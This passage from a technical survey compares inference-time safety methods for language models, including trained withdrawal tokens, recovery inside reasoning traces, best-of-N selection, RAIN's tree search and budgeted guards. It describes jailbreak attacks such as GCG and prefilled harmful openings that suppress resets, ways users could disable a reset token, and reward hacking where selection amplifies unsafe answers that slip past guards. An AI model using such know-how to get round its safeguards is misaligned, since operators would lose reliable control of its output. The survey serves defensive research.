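Fine-tuning was enough for the planted text, which closely resembles the training examples. Reinforcement learning added nothing there but made a large difference on harmful queries, where the model had to detect harm in its own writing. This supports training on the model's own errors. GCG attacks on the full method succeeded only 4.7% and 4.3% of the time on two benchmarks. Sel and colleagues report the same two rates for an adaptive version of the attack that tries to suppress the withdrawal tokens.

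In their ablation, one model had mostly learned to repair its answers, although they suggest that reinforcement learning also makes a model less likely to write harmful text in the first place. Attack success on harmful queries was 1% with withdrawal and 18% when they blocked the withdrawal tokens, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without withdrawal. Learning to repair fits the reward scheme, which gives the same +1 for a successful repair as for an answer that needed none. Blocking withdrawal only in the middle of answers gave 7%, so much of the protection came from withdrawals near the beginning, where a full reset would have discarded little text.

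The critic's accuracy seems to matter less than one might expect. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples, but attack success on harmful queries was still only 2% to 4% with a weaker critic that was 82% accurate. However, accuracy on a small set does not show which errors a critic makes. Training on many answers may average out scattered mistakes, but a type of harm that the critic always misses will never produce a penalty.

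The critic also uses a very broad definition of a violation. In one example from its instructions, an answer calls a registered nurse "she", and the critic is supposed to mark this and suggest "they". A model trained on such judgements may withdraw text that most readers would accept. Sel and colleagues do not report how often their models withdraw harmless text, nor do they name the judge used for the attack results. The models' scores on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed by at most half a percentage point, but the benchmark questions rarely call for a decision about safety.

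### Recovery inside a reasoning trace

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can become unsafe. *Self-ReSET* trains models to recover while they are still reasoning. It has no withdrawal token. The unsafe reasoning stays in the text, and the model has to change direction in what it writes next.

The model is trained to continue from unsafe reasoning that it produced itself. As it works on a set of 3,000 harmful and harmless prompts, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks its reasoning. If the guard flags the reasoning as unsafe, the program cuts the text at the first flagged token and stores the result. It keeps at most 256 of these openings and discards the oldest, so that they reflect the model's current mistakes. The model then continues from a stored opening 16 times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and, for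 a harmless prompt, not a refusal, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts recover, each success counts as about +1.7 and each failure as about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces whatever the four did. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the rewards don't differ, and the program leaves the group out.

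The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two sets of jailbreak prompts. For each set, the columns give the result before training, after reinforcement learning that always starts from the prompt but otherwise matches *Self-ReSET*, and after *Self-ReSET*.

| Model | WildJailbreak: before | From prompts | *Self-ReSET* | Fortress: before | From prompts | *Self-ReSET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
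| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 49.6 | 66.4 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 48.0 | 74.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 95.1 | 48.9 | 62.7 | 77.2 |

On direct harmful requests, training from prompts did about as well for two of the three models, so the advantage is mainly in resisting disguised requests. The trained models still answered more than 96% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The evaluation is also cleaner than most in this literature, because Llama Guard 3, which judged the safety of the final answers, played no part in the training.

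The models recovered less often when the unsafe reasoning was longer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe answers 74.8% of the time when it had to continue from the first 50 tokens of an unsafe trace, but only 39.7% of the time when it had to continue from the full trace. The newer Qwen3-8B's rate fell much less, from 87.7% to 81.1%. On prompts that hide the harmful aim inside innocent-looking reasoning, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers only 23.5% and 37% of the time after training, up from 0% before it.

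Missed detections during training may be part of the reason. On 2,935 partial reasoning traces, with GPT-4o's labels as the standard, the guard missed 904 of the unsafe traces, or roughly a third of them. The reported figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 104 of about 340 safe traces, or 30%. *Self-ReSET* takes false alarms to be rare because 94.2% of the flagged traces were unsafe, but nearly nine in ten of all the traces were unsafe. False alarms do little damage in this method because the model just practises from a harmless opening, whereas missed traces never become training examples.

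Other reasoning models learn to reconsider from prepared examples. *Self-ReSET* starts from the model's own failures, while *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) has one language model write reasoning that turns towards safety, for another model to learn from. The model writing the examples is instructed to assume there are risks even where nobody has mentioned them, which could teach excessive caution. Reconsidering in this way resembles rollback with a buffer as long as the whole reasoning trace, provided the service hides the trace. Otherwise, users can see the harmful reasoning along with the change of mind.

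A model can also change course in the visible answer without withdrawing anything. *SafeRI* (2026) trains models that read both images and text to do this. Its training examples break off just before the first clearly risky token, then continue with a phrase such as "I should stop here" and something safe. A recogniser switches this behaviour on, but its score takes effect only at the next step, so it cannot undo a token the model has already chosen. The method needs no buffer, but it depends on recognising the danger before harmful text appears.

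### Trained and external rollback compared

A trained model needs no separate guard while it is answering users, because it computes the probability of withdrawing its text each time it computes the probabilities for the next token. Llama Guard 2, a critic or Qwen3Guard supplied the judgements during training instead. If the operator's safety policy changes, the model may need new training, whereas an external guard may need only new instructions.

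No experiment compares the trained methods directly with CARE. In the closest comparison, Zhang and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from their baseline models at a temperature of 1 and kept the safer one. A single answer from the reset-trained model was still safer. If the two draws had been independent, both answers from the Llama baseline would have been unsafe on only about 2.1% of prompts, below the reset-trained model's 2.8%. The actual rate was higher, so the draws must have tended to fail on the same prompts. The result favours training over one plain retry, but it gives little evidence about a rollback system that changes the next attempt.

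The main risk of the trained approach is that one network both writes the text and detects the harm. A model that does not recognise an instruction as dangerous may write it and then fail to withdraw it. An attack can also both make the model write harmful text and stop it from resetting. The fine-tuned Llama model without DPO provides some evidence of this. It reset in 66.7% of cases when an attacker prefilled a harmful opening, but in only 4.0% under GCG, although at least 60.5% of its answers under GCG were harmful. GCG was not designed to suppress resets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that attack prompts are so unlike the training data that they interfere with the model's ability to reset. DPO raised the reset rate under GCG to 69.0%, but the figures for AutoDAN show that this extra training does not remove the problem.

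An external guard reads the same text and can share some of these weaknesses, especially if it comes from the same model family. But an attacker has to get past a second set of weights, and the operator can leave parts of the prompt out of the guard's input. The operator can also measure the guard's errors separately and replace the guard without changing the generator.

Trained withdrawal also depends on the serving software. Zhang and colleagues assume that users cannot put the reset token in a prompt or change its probability. If a service lets customers adjust token probabilities and does not exclude the reset token, customers can turn the protection off. If the software running the model ignores the token, users see the harmful draft along with its replacement.

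The two approaches can be combined, with the model withdrawing text it recognises as unsafe and a guard checking the rest. If each missed 5% of unsafe passages independently, only 0.25% would get past both, but if they missed the same passages, the rate would stay at 5%. An operator would have to measure this overlap on attack prompts as well as ordinary ones, because the model's own detection is most likely to fail on attacks.

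## Generating several candidates and choosing the safest

A retry loop accepts the first text that passes the guard, even if another draw would have been much better. Best-of-N instead draws N independent answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. It can fail if every candidate is unsafe or if an unsafe candidate scores higher than a safe one.

### The chance that a safe candidate exists

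If each of N candidates is unsafe with probability u, independently of the others, then all N are unsafe with probability u^N, and at least one is safe with probability 1 − u^N.

| Chance that one candidate is unsafe | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |

Getting at least one safe candidate with 95% probability takes 29 draws when the probability u that a draw is unsafe is 0.90, and 299 when u is 0.99. The system returns a safe answer that often only if the score always ranks a safe candidate first when there is one. If the score were pure noise, the chosen answer would be safe with probability 1 − u, however many candidates were drawn.

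The formula also applies only to a single prompt, so using an average u for a set of prompts greatly overstates how well best-of-N works. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful prompts, prefilling each answer with an opening that already complied. Single answers were harmful 54.0% of the time. When the answer was chosen from 64 candidates, 34.3% were still harmful, although 64 candidates would almost always include a safe one if every prompt had a u of 0.54. The model may have almost never written a safe continuation for about a third of the prompts, or the reward model, which rated general quality, may have sometimes scored a harmful answer highest. The published rates do not show how much each contributed.

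### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a user asks how to remove mould from a bathroom wall, and the model writes four answers. Each answer has a safety score from 0 to 1 and a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, both invented for this example.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Helpfulness − 20 × (1 − safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Declines to discuss cleaning chemicals | 0.99 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B. Recommends diluted bleach, gloves and an open window, and warns against mixing cleaners | 0.93 | 7 | 5.6 |
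| C. Gives fuller instructions but leaves out the warning | 0.82 | 8 | 4.4 |
| D. Recommends adding another cleaner to the bleach, which can release toxic gas | 0.15 | 9 | −8.0 |

Taking the highest safety score selects A, the refusal. A refusal contains almost nothing for a guard to flag, and the score doesn't measure whether a candidate answers the question, so this rule picks an empty refusal over a good answer whenever the refusal scores even slightly higher. The difference between 0.99 and 0.93 may also mean little, because many guards are badly calibrated.

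If the system rejects every answer with a safety score below 0.80 and then takes the most helpful one left, it selects C. This rule treats scores of 0.82 and 0.99 as equally good, so it tends to pick answers that only just pass. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would select B, and raising it to 0.95 would leave only the refusal.

A weighted score is helpfulness minus a weighted penalty for estimated risk. With a weight of 20, it selects B. The result depends heavily on the weight. A weight of 1 would select the toxic mixture, 5 would select C, and 200 would select the refusal.

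When every candidate is unsafe, the threshold rule can reject them all, so it needs a fallback such as a prepared refusal. The other two rules always return a candidate, so they will return an unsafe one unless the designer adds a minimum score.

Some systems combine these rules. The score in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) equals helpfulness while the estimated harm is below a limit and drops steeply once the harm exceeds it. A human expert judged 76 of 80 answers chosen this way to be safe and 73 to be helpful. The test compared two ways of training the generator, so it does not show how much the selection rule contributed.

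*Safety Game* (2025) always includes a prepared safe reply among the candidates and can choose between candidates at random with calculated probabilities. It caps the average risk of this random choice, measured relative to the prepared reply. In a simplified version for the mould example, with risk defined as one minus the safety score and a cap of 0.10, the system could return C 27% of the time and B otherwise. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, this selector did better on all three reported measures than filtering and then ranking the same candidates with the same scores. However, its guarantee is weaker than that of filtering, because a candidate whose own risk exceeds the cap can still reach some users.

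### The score has to rank answers to the same prompt

Guard benchmarks measure how well a score separates safe from unsafe texts across many prompts, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that puts the best answer first and reverses the other three orders three of the six possible pairs correctly. So does a judge that ranks those three correctly but puts the best answer last. The first judge selects the best answer, while the second selects the 0.70 answer, which is 0.20 worse.

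An error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Llama Guard, for example, gave even blank responses low safety scores after unsafe prompts. If this bias affects all answers to a prompt equally, the same answer is still chosen, although a fixed threshold might reject them all.

Reward models have a similar property because of how engineers train them. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training fits scores r to their choices with the formula

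P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that an answer is preferred. Adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change that chance, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The model can rank candidates, but the same score may mean different things for different prompts, which makes it a poor basis for a fixed threshold.

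### Whole answers or short blocks

A system can apply the same selection rules to whole answers or to short blocks. After a rollback, for example, it can generate four versions of the next 40 tokens, keep the best and continue from there. Beam search is a related method that keeps several of the best partial answers at each stage.

Choosing among candidates one block at a time can produce a safe answer more often than choosing among whole answers, for the same amount of generated text. Suppose an answer has five blocks, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsafe. A whole answer is then safe only 17% of the time, and a set of four whole answers includes at least one safe answer 52% of the time. If the system instead generates four versions of each block, it generates just as many tokens but has a 96% chance of finding a safe version at every stage.

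The calculation assumes that the safety score is perfectly accurate and that the blocks are independent. In practice, a compliant opening affects every later block. When whole answers are resampled instead, each one starts from the beginning, so some may open with a refusal.

Lin and Zhang tested both approaches. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were almost the same: best-of-64 left 34.3% of answers harmful, and beam search over blocks left 34.9%. On a 3-billion-parameter model with a weaker reward model, single answers were harmful 67.8% of the time. Best-of-64 lowered this only to 65.9%, and block search to 63.5%. But the attacker had written the opening in every case, which removed the main advantage of whole-answer selection. The two approaches might compare differently on ordinary prompts.

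Selecting with a general reward model lowered the larger model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 6.0% with a single answer to 0.4% with best-of-64. Choosing the answer with the highest safety score could easily have raised it.

Lin and Zhang's own method changes how the candidates are generated. When the model is very uncertain about the next token, the program picks a token to insert using the reward model's gradient, which indicates how changes to the text would affect the reward. It generates several versions of the following segment this way and keeps the one with the highest reward. With this method, 26.2% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were still harmful. In a separate ablation, replacing the gradient-guided segments with ordinary samples raised the rate from 26.0% to 38.0%. This suggests that a shortage of safe candidates was a serious limit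 for this attack, much as plain resampling gained little in CARE.

### RAIN's search through a tree

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) was an early attempt, in 2023, to search for safe text this way. It builds a tree whose nodes are short runs of tokens, called token sets. The root is the prompt plus all the text fixed so far, and each path down from it is a possible continuation.

The program keeps three numbers for each node. The model's probability for the token set is p, the number of visits so far is n, and the average safety score of the texts that pass through the node is v. One round of the search works as follows:

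1. Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest value of v + c × p × √(total visits to all the children) / (1 + n). Repeat until there are no further children.
2. Ask the generator whether its own text up to this point is harmful or harmless. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The program asks again with the answer labels swapped and averages the two results, because a model may simply prefer option A.
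3. Update v and n for every node on the path. Sibling nodes with a similar meaning receive a smaller update.
4. Sample several continuations of the last node and attach them as its children.
5. Rewind to the root, keeping the tree and all its numbers.

The first term of the formula favours continuations that have scored well. The second favours probable continuations with few visits, and Li and colleagues set its weight, c, to 2. Suppose that the root has three children after four visits, and that an unvisited node starts with a v of 0:

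| Token set | p | n | v | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, you could" | 0.70 | 3 | −1 | −0.30 |
| "It depends on" | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "I can't help" | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the next round, the search tries "I can't help", although the model assigns almost five times the probability to "Sure, you could". If the new text scores +1, the formula gives about 1.34 for that node and the search returns to it. The search therefore visits high-scoring continuations more often.

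After a minimum number of rounds, the search stops once the root's most-visited child has a v at or above a threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The program then adds that child to the answer and starts a new search from there. RAIN therefore fails open at the maximum, because it adds the child even if its v is well below the threshold. It also never reconsiders text it has added, so a bad opening stays in every later search.

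Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with GPT-4 judging the answers. For LLaMA 30B, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model, the share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 97%, with no loss of helpfulness. They also ran a control in which the model generated 500 complete answers and picked the one it preferred. Except for the accuracy of self-evaluation, the figures are percentages of harmless answers:

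| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | One answer | Choice from 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

For LLaMA 7B, choosing from 500 random answers worked no better than taking one, because the model could not reliably identify the harmless ones. Nearly two thirds of its single answers were already harmless, so 500 draws must have included plenty of harmless answers for most prompts, but its accuracy in classifying them was 52%, barely better than chance. LLaMA 30B classified answers more accurately and gained six percentage points from selection, but still chose a harmful answer for about 12% of the prompts. Li and colleagues suggest instead that 500 answers are too few because the number of possible texts is immense, which does not fit the table well.

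RAIN improved even the 7-billion-parameter models, although they were poor judges. This may be partly because RAIN averages the scores of many texts that share a beginning, whereas choosing from 500 answers relies on the model's rating of each one. If a judge is right 52% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 100 judgements is right about 65% of the time. However, averaging cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, and the much larger gain at 30 billion parameters suggests that the judge's quality still mattered a great deal.

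The details of the search seem to have mattered less. Under GCG attacks on a 13-billion-parameter chat model, 19% of attacks succeeded against full RAIN. The rate was 27% when similarity updates, the exploration term, and the addition of extra nodes when existing ones were poor were all three removed. Removing the exploration term, by setting c to zero, accounted for only two of these eight percentage points.

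Human ratings of RAIN's answers give some support to GPT-4's ratings. Ten evaluators rated 96.6% of LLaMA-2 13B's answers harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it. GPT-4's figures were slightly higher, at 98.3% and 91.1%, but showed about the same improvement.

### Spending fewer calls on the judge

Tree search has to score many partial texts, and each score takes computation that could have produced another candidate. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with Llama 3 8B as the generator and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They prefilled ten tokens of a harmful answer and let the model write up to 32 more. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations available, roughly 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, about 70% against beam search, and about 80% against Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes RAIN's search.

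Increasing the number of children per node in beam search from two to four lowered attack success from 78.1% to 56.2%, but raised computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. For Monte Carlo tree search, looking two steps further ahead lowered attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 prompts and that the improvement for Monte Carlo tree search came from a single prompt.

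Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes search less efficient, but for beam search this depends on how they define efficiency. Their measure is log(limit / computation) / attack success, and they chose the limit. With their limit of 500 trillion operations, the narrower search scores 1.80 and the wider one 0.80. With a limit of 5,000 trillion, the wider search would score higher, at 4.89 to 4.75. The direct comparison at equal computation is better evidence for best-of-N, though it uses the same small sample.

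Their solution is a judge that scores every possible next token at once. An ordinary judge gives one score to one candidate text per call, so comparing ten next tokens for each of four partial answers takes 40 calls. The new judge processes each partial answer once and returns a predicted score for every token in the vocabulary, so four calls are enough. To keep the text fluent, the search considers only tokens to which the generator assigns a reasonably high probability. It retains the highest-scoring partial answers and shares the KV cache between answers that begin the same way.

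Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to score four million prefixes from an existing collection of conversations, then trained this judge to predict each prefix's score from the text before its last token. They report that the resulting search reduces attack success considerably more than best-of-N for the same computation, even when best-of-N also shares its cache. But because the new judge was trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, its scores take less computation to produce but are no more accurate.

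### Setting the weight on safety

A weighted score needs a weight, and designers often pick it by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit on average harm. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and ranks answers by

r − λc

To find the weight λ, the operator collects typical prompts, generates several answers to each and sets a limit τ on the average cost c. Each trial value of λ gives every answer a weight of e^((r − λc)/β), where β controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Raising λ shifts weight towards harmless answers, so the average cost never rises, and the operator can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range.

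For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers and β = 1. One answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0, the more helpful answer receives most of the weight and the average cost is 0.46. With λ = 0.5, both receive the same weight and the average cost is 0. If the limit on average cost is 0, the smallest λ that satisfies it is 0.5.

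Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for error, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the resulting range. They then selected the best of 20 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with these results:

| Limit on average cost | Calculated λ | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
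| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The method met every achievable limit. λ jumps to 17.37 because −4.50 is close to the lowest average the model can reach, and at that point helpfulness has almost no influence on the choice. The calculated λ is only approximately right for best-of-N, because the theory describes sampling answers in proportion to their weights, while best-of-N always takes the answer with the top score.

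A limit on average cost still allows rare severe failures. If the limit is −4, a set of 99 answers with a cost of −4.2 and one with a cost of 15 satisfies it, because the average is just below −4. The costs are also hard to interpret, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons, so its scale has no natural zero. They used a limit of −4 for Llama but 0.8 for a Qwen model.

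How much the penalty improved safety depends on the evaluator. When separate reward and cost models scored answers to 1,024 test prompts, LARA's weight gave the best balance among the methods that leave the generator unchanged. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same kind of answers, the results for best-of-20 were almost the same with no penalty, LARA's penalty or a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the other evaluators. They may be right, but it is also possible that the penalty mainly improves what cost models measure. In both evaluations, a generator trained for safety did better than selection from one without that training.

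### A safety budget for every answer

InferenceGuard limits the total cost of each answer instead of the average over many answers. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer a budget d. A cost function assigns a cost of zero or more to each new piece of text, and the program updates the remaining budget z:

z(next) = (z − cost) / γ

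When γ is 1, each cost is subtracted from the budget, so an answer that starts with 1.0 and incurs costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 has 0.8, then 0.5, then −0.1 left. A γ below 1 makes later costs count for less. Once the budget reaches zero, the answer receives an infinite penalty, or in practice a very large one. Costs cannot be negative, so harmless text written later cannot restore the budget.

The program applies this rule while it searches among partial answers. If the cost function can score unfinished text, the program uses those scores directly. If the function can score only finished answers, a small network called a critic estimates how a partial answer is likely to end. The critic reads the generator's internal state and the remaining budget, so it does not have to process the text again.

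The title's "almost surely safe" is a mathematical term meaning safe with probability one. Ji and colleagues prove that if a way of generating text has a finite expected cost under the infinite penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. This makes sense, because any real chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite. The theorem has three important limits:

- "Safe" means that the total from the chosen cost function stays within the budget. If the function gives a dangerous instruction a cost of zero, an answer containing it still counts as safe.
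- Some way of generating an answer within the budget has to exist. The theorem does not create one for a prompt on which the model produces only costly text.
- The theorem describes an ideal solution to the problem. A real search tries a limited number of continuations and may rely on a critic's estimates, so it can miss that solution.

The measured safety rates were 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which did. About one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers was therefore unsafe, so the theorem's guarantee does not hold for every model in practice. The budget is still useful in selection because it prevents a very helpful ending from compensating for harm earlier in the answer.

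### Stopping when the score is high enough

Drawing a fixed number of candidates wastes computation if the first one is already good. A system can instead stop at the first candidate that reaches a threshold, as Welbl and colleagues' system did, and use the best one so far if time runs out. If each candidate has a 60% chance of passing and the limit is five, the system draws 1.65 candidates on average. Stopping early also leaves fewer chances for a scoring error to make the system select unsafe text.

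Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense*, describe such a system at eBay. It writes summaries of evidence for disputes over card payments. The program generates a group of candidates in parallel and runs several checks on each, including checks for personal data, prohibited content and the required format. Each check gives a result g between 0 and 1 and has a weight w. The compliance score is the weighted average:

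C = Σ(w × g) / Σw

If the best score so far reaches the threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it generates another group, until it reaches the time limit.

A weighted average is a risky way to enforce strict rules. If ten checks have equal weight, a summary that exposes an account number but passes the other nine checks gets a score of 0.90. It would meet a threshold of 0.90 and rank above a candidate with several minor formatting faults. A safer design would reject any candidate that fails a critical check and use the average only to rank the rest.

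The description is also inconsistent about what happens at the time limit. The published algorithm returns the best candidate even if it scores below the threshold, so it fails open. Elsewhere, Sundar and Morabia write that the system returns only compliant text, and a diagram shows low-scoring cases going to a person for review. An engineer who copied only the algorithm would leave out that review.

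According to the paper, a typical run makes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. Sundar and Morabia report no ablations, so they do not compare this setup with a single candidate, a different threshold or a different number of attempts. The compliance figure comes from the same kind of score that the system uses to select candidates.

eBay's side won 45.7% of disputes with the new summaries and 34.6% in a control group, but the cases were not randomly assigned. Much of the 11-point difference seems to come from the mix of cases. Fraud disputes, which had higher win rates in both groups, made up 76% of the cases with new summaries and only 46% of the controls. The difference was 1.8 points among fraud disputes and 7.5 points among disputes over items that had not arrived. If both groups had the same mix, the overall difference would be about three to five points,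 and better summaries could account for that even if selecting among candidates contributed nothing.

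## How a larger search can select unsafe output

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its score is too high, and a larger set of candidates makes it more likely that one with a badly inflated score is chosen. Auctions have the same problem, since the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the economists' name for this problem, the winner's curse.

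In an invented example, 99% of a model's answers have a true quality between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and their score equals that quality. The other 1% are worthless but score 11, perhaps because they are long and sound confident.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality | Chance that the chosen answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 1% |
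| 4 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 10% |
| 64 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 47% |
| 256 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 92% |

Adding candidates helps up to about ten. Beyond that, the search increasingly selects answers whose scores are too high. The average score of the selected answers keeps rising, so an operator who tracked only the score would think the output was steadily improving. Testing randomly drawn answers would not reveal much either, because the score is exactly right for 99% of them.

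### Why true quality can rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern systematically. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. As the number of candidates n grew, the grade first rose and then fell. The gain followed the formula

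gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Because d grows very slowly with n, it rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 over this range. Larger reward models, and models trained on more comparisons, gave better results.

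If true quality and the random noise in the score are independent and both follow a bell curve, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Selection raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a two-point gain in score brings a one-point gain in quality. Random noise of this kind therefore does not explain the fall in quality, which requires the score to become less reliable at the top end. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

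Their "true" grades came from another model of the same family, which may share some of the small models' mistakes. The peak might therefore fall at a different point if humans did the grading.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad the damage can get. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on ordinary answers to a prompt. Leaving out constants, the shortfall compared with a good way of answering is at most

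R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε√N

R is the highest possible reward, and C is large when the model rarely writes the good answers. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term grows with √N, because the reward model can be badly wrong about a rare answer. An answer that makes up 1/N of the model's output has a fair chance of appearing among N draws. If the reward model is wrong only about this answer, the error there can be as large as ε√N without changing the average. Four times as many candidates can therefore double the damage. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses about this much.

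The outcome therefore depends on the rare answers with extreme scores, known as the tail of the distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to work out when best-of-N keeps improving and when it goes wrong. Tails are hard to predict from ordinary answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots the true scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and the scores depart from a bell curve mainly in the tails. The same study fits the highest gain in true reward to a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Under that formula, more data helps slowly, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

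### Choosing where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues look for the best number of candidates directly. They replace each score by its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected answer is

∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

The factor N × u^(N−1) describes how likely the highest of N percentiles is to fall at u. Quality peaks where a small change in N makes no difference, which gives the condition

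∫ q(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

Their program, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. For the invented example above, the solution is N = 9.5, which agrees with the table. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher scores.

The method assumes that there is only one turning point, which is not always true. Khalaf and colleagues state too general a theorem, that for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so it turns twice. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion holds if average quality has a single peak as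 the score percentile rises, which seems a reasonable description of many reward models.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection at its best setting gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one. HedgeTune found the peak when true quality rose and then fell, but when the score was misleading from the start, the best policy was not to select at all.

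To use HedgeTune, an operator needs a sample of answers with trustworthy quality ratings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger but slower judge model. For rare safety failures, the sample would have to be large. With 256 candidates, the winner usually comes from roughly the top 1% of scores, and only about ten of 1,000 rated answers would fall in that range. The result is also an average over prompts, and the best N for an ordinary question may be far too high for a dangerous one.

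### Contamination and amplification

A common precaution is to have a guard model remove unsafe candidates before the reward model ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto show in their study of safety hacking that this arrangement can fail in two stages. First, the guard passes some unsafe answers, which they call contamination. The reward model may then rank these answers above the safe ones, which they call amplification. The guard's error rate determines the contamination but doesn't measure the amplification.

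To describe the competition, choose any reward level t. Let S be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the guard and has a reward above t. Let U be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The chance that the system selects an unsafe answer from N independent draws is at least

(1 − S)^N − (1 − S − U)^N

The first part is the chance that no accepted safe answer scores above t. Subtracting the second part removes the cases in which no accepted unsafe answer does either. In the cases that remain, an unsafe answer has beaten every accepted safe one. By the same reasoning, the chance is at most

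1 − (1 − U)^N + (1 − S − U)^N

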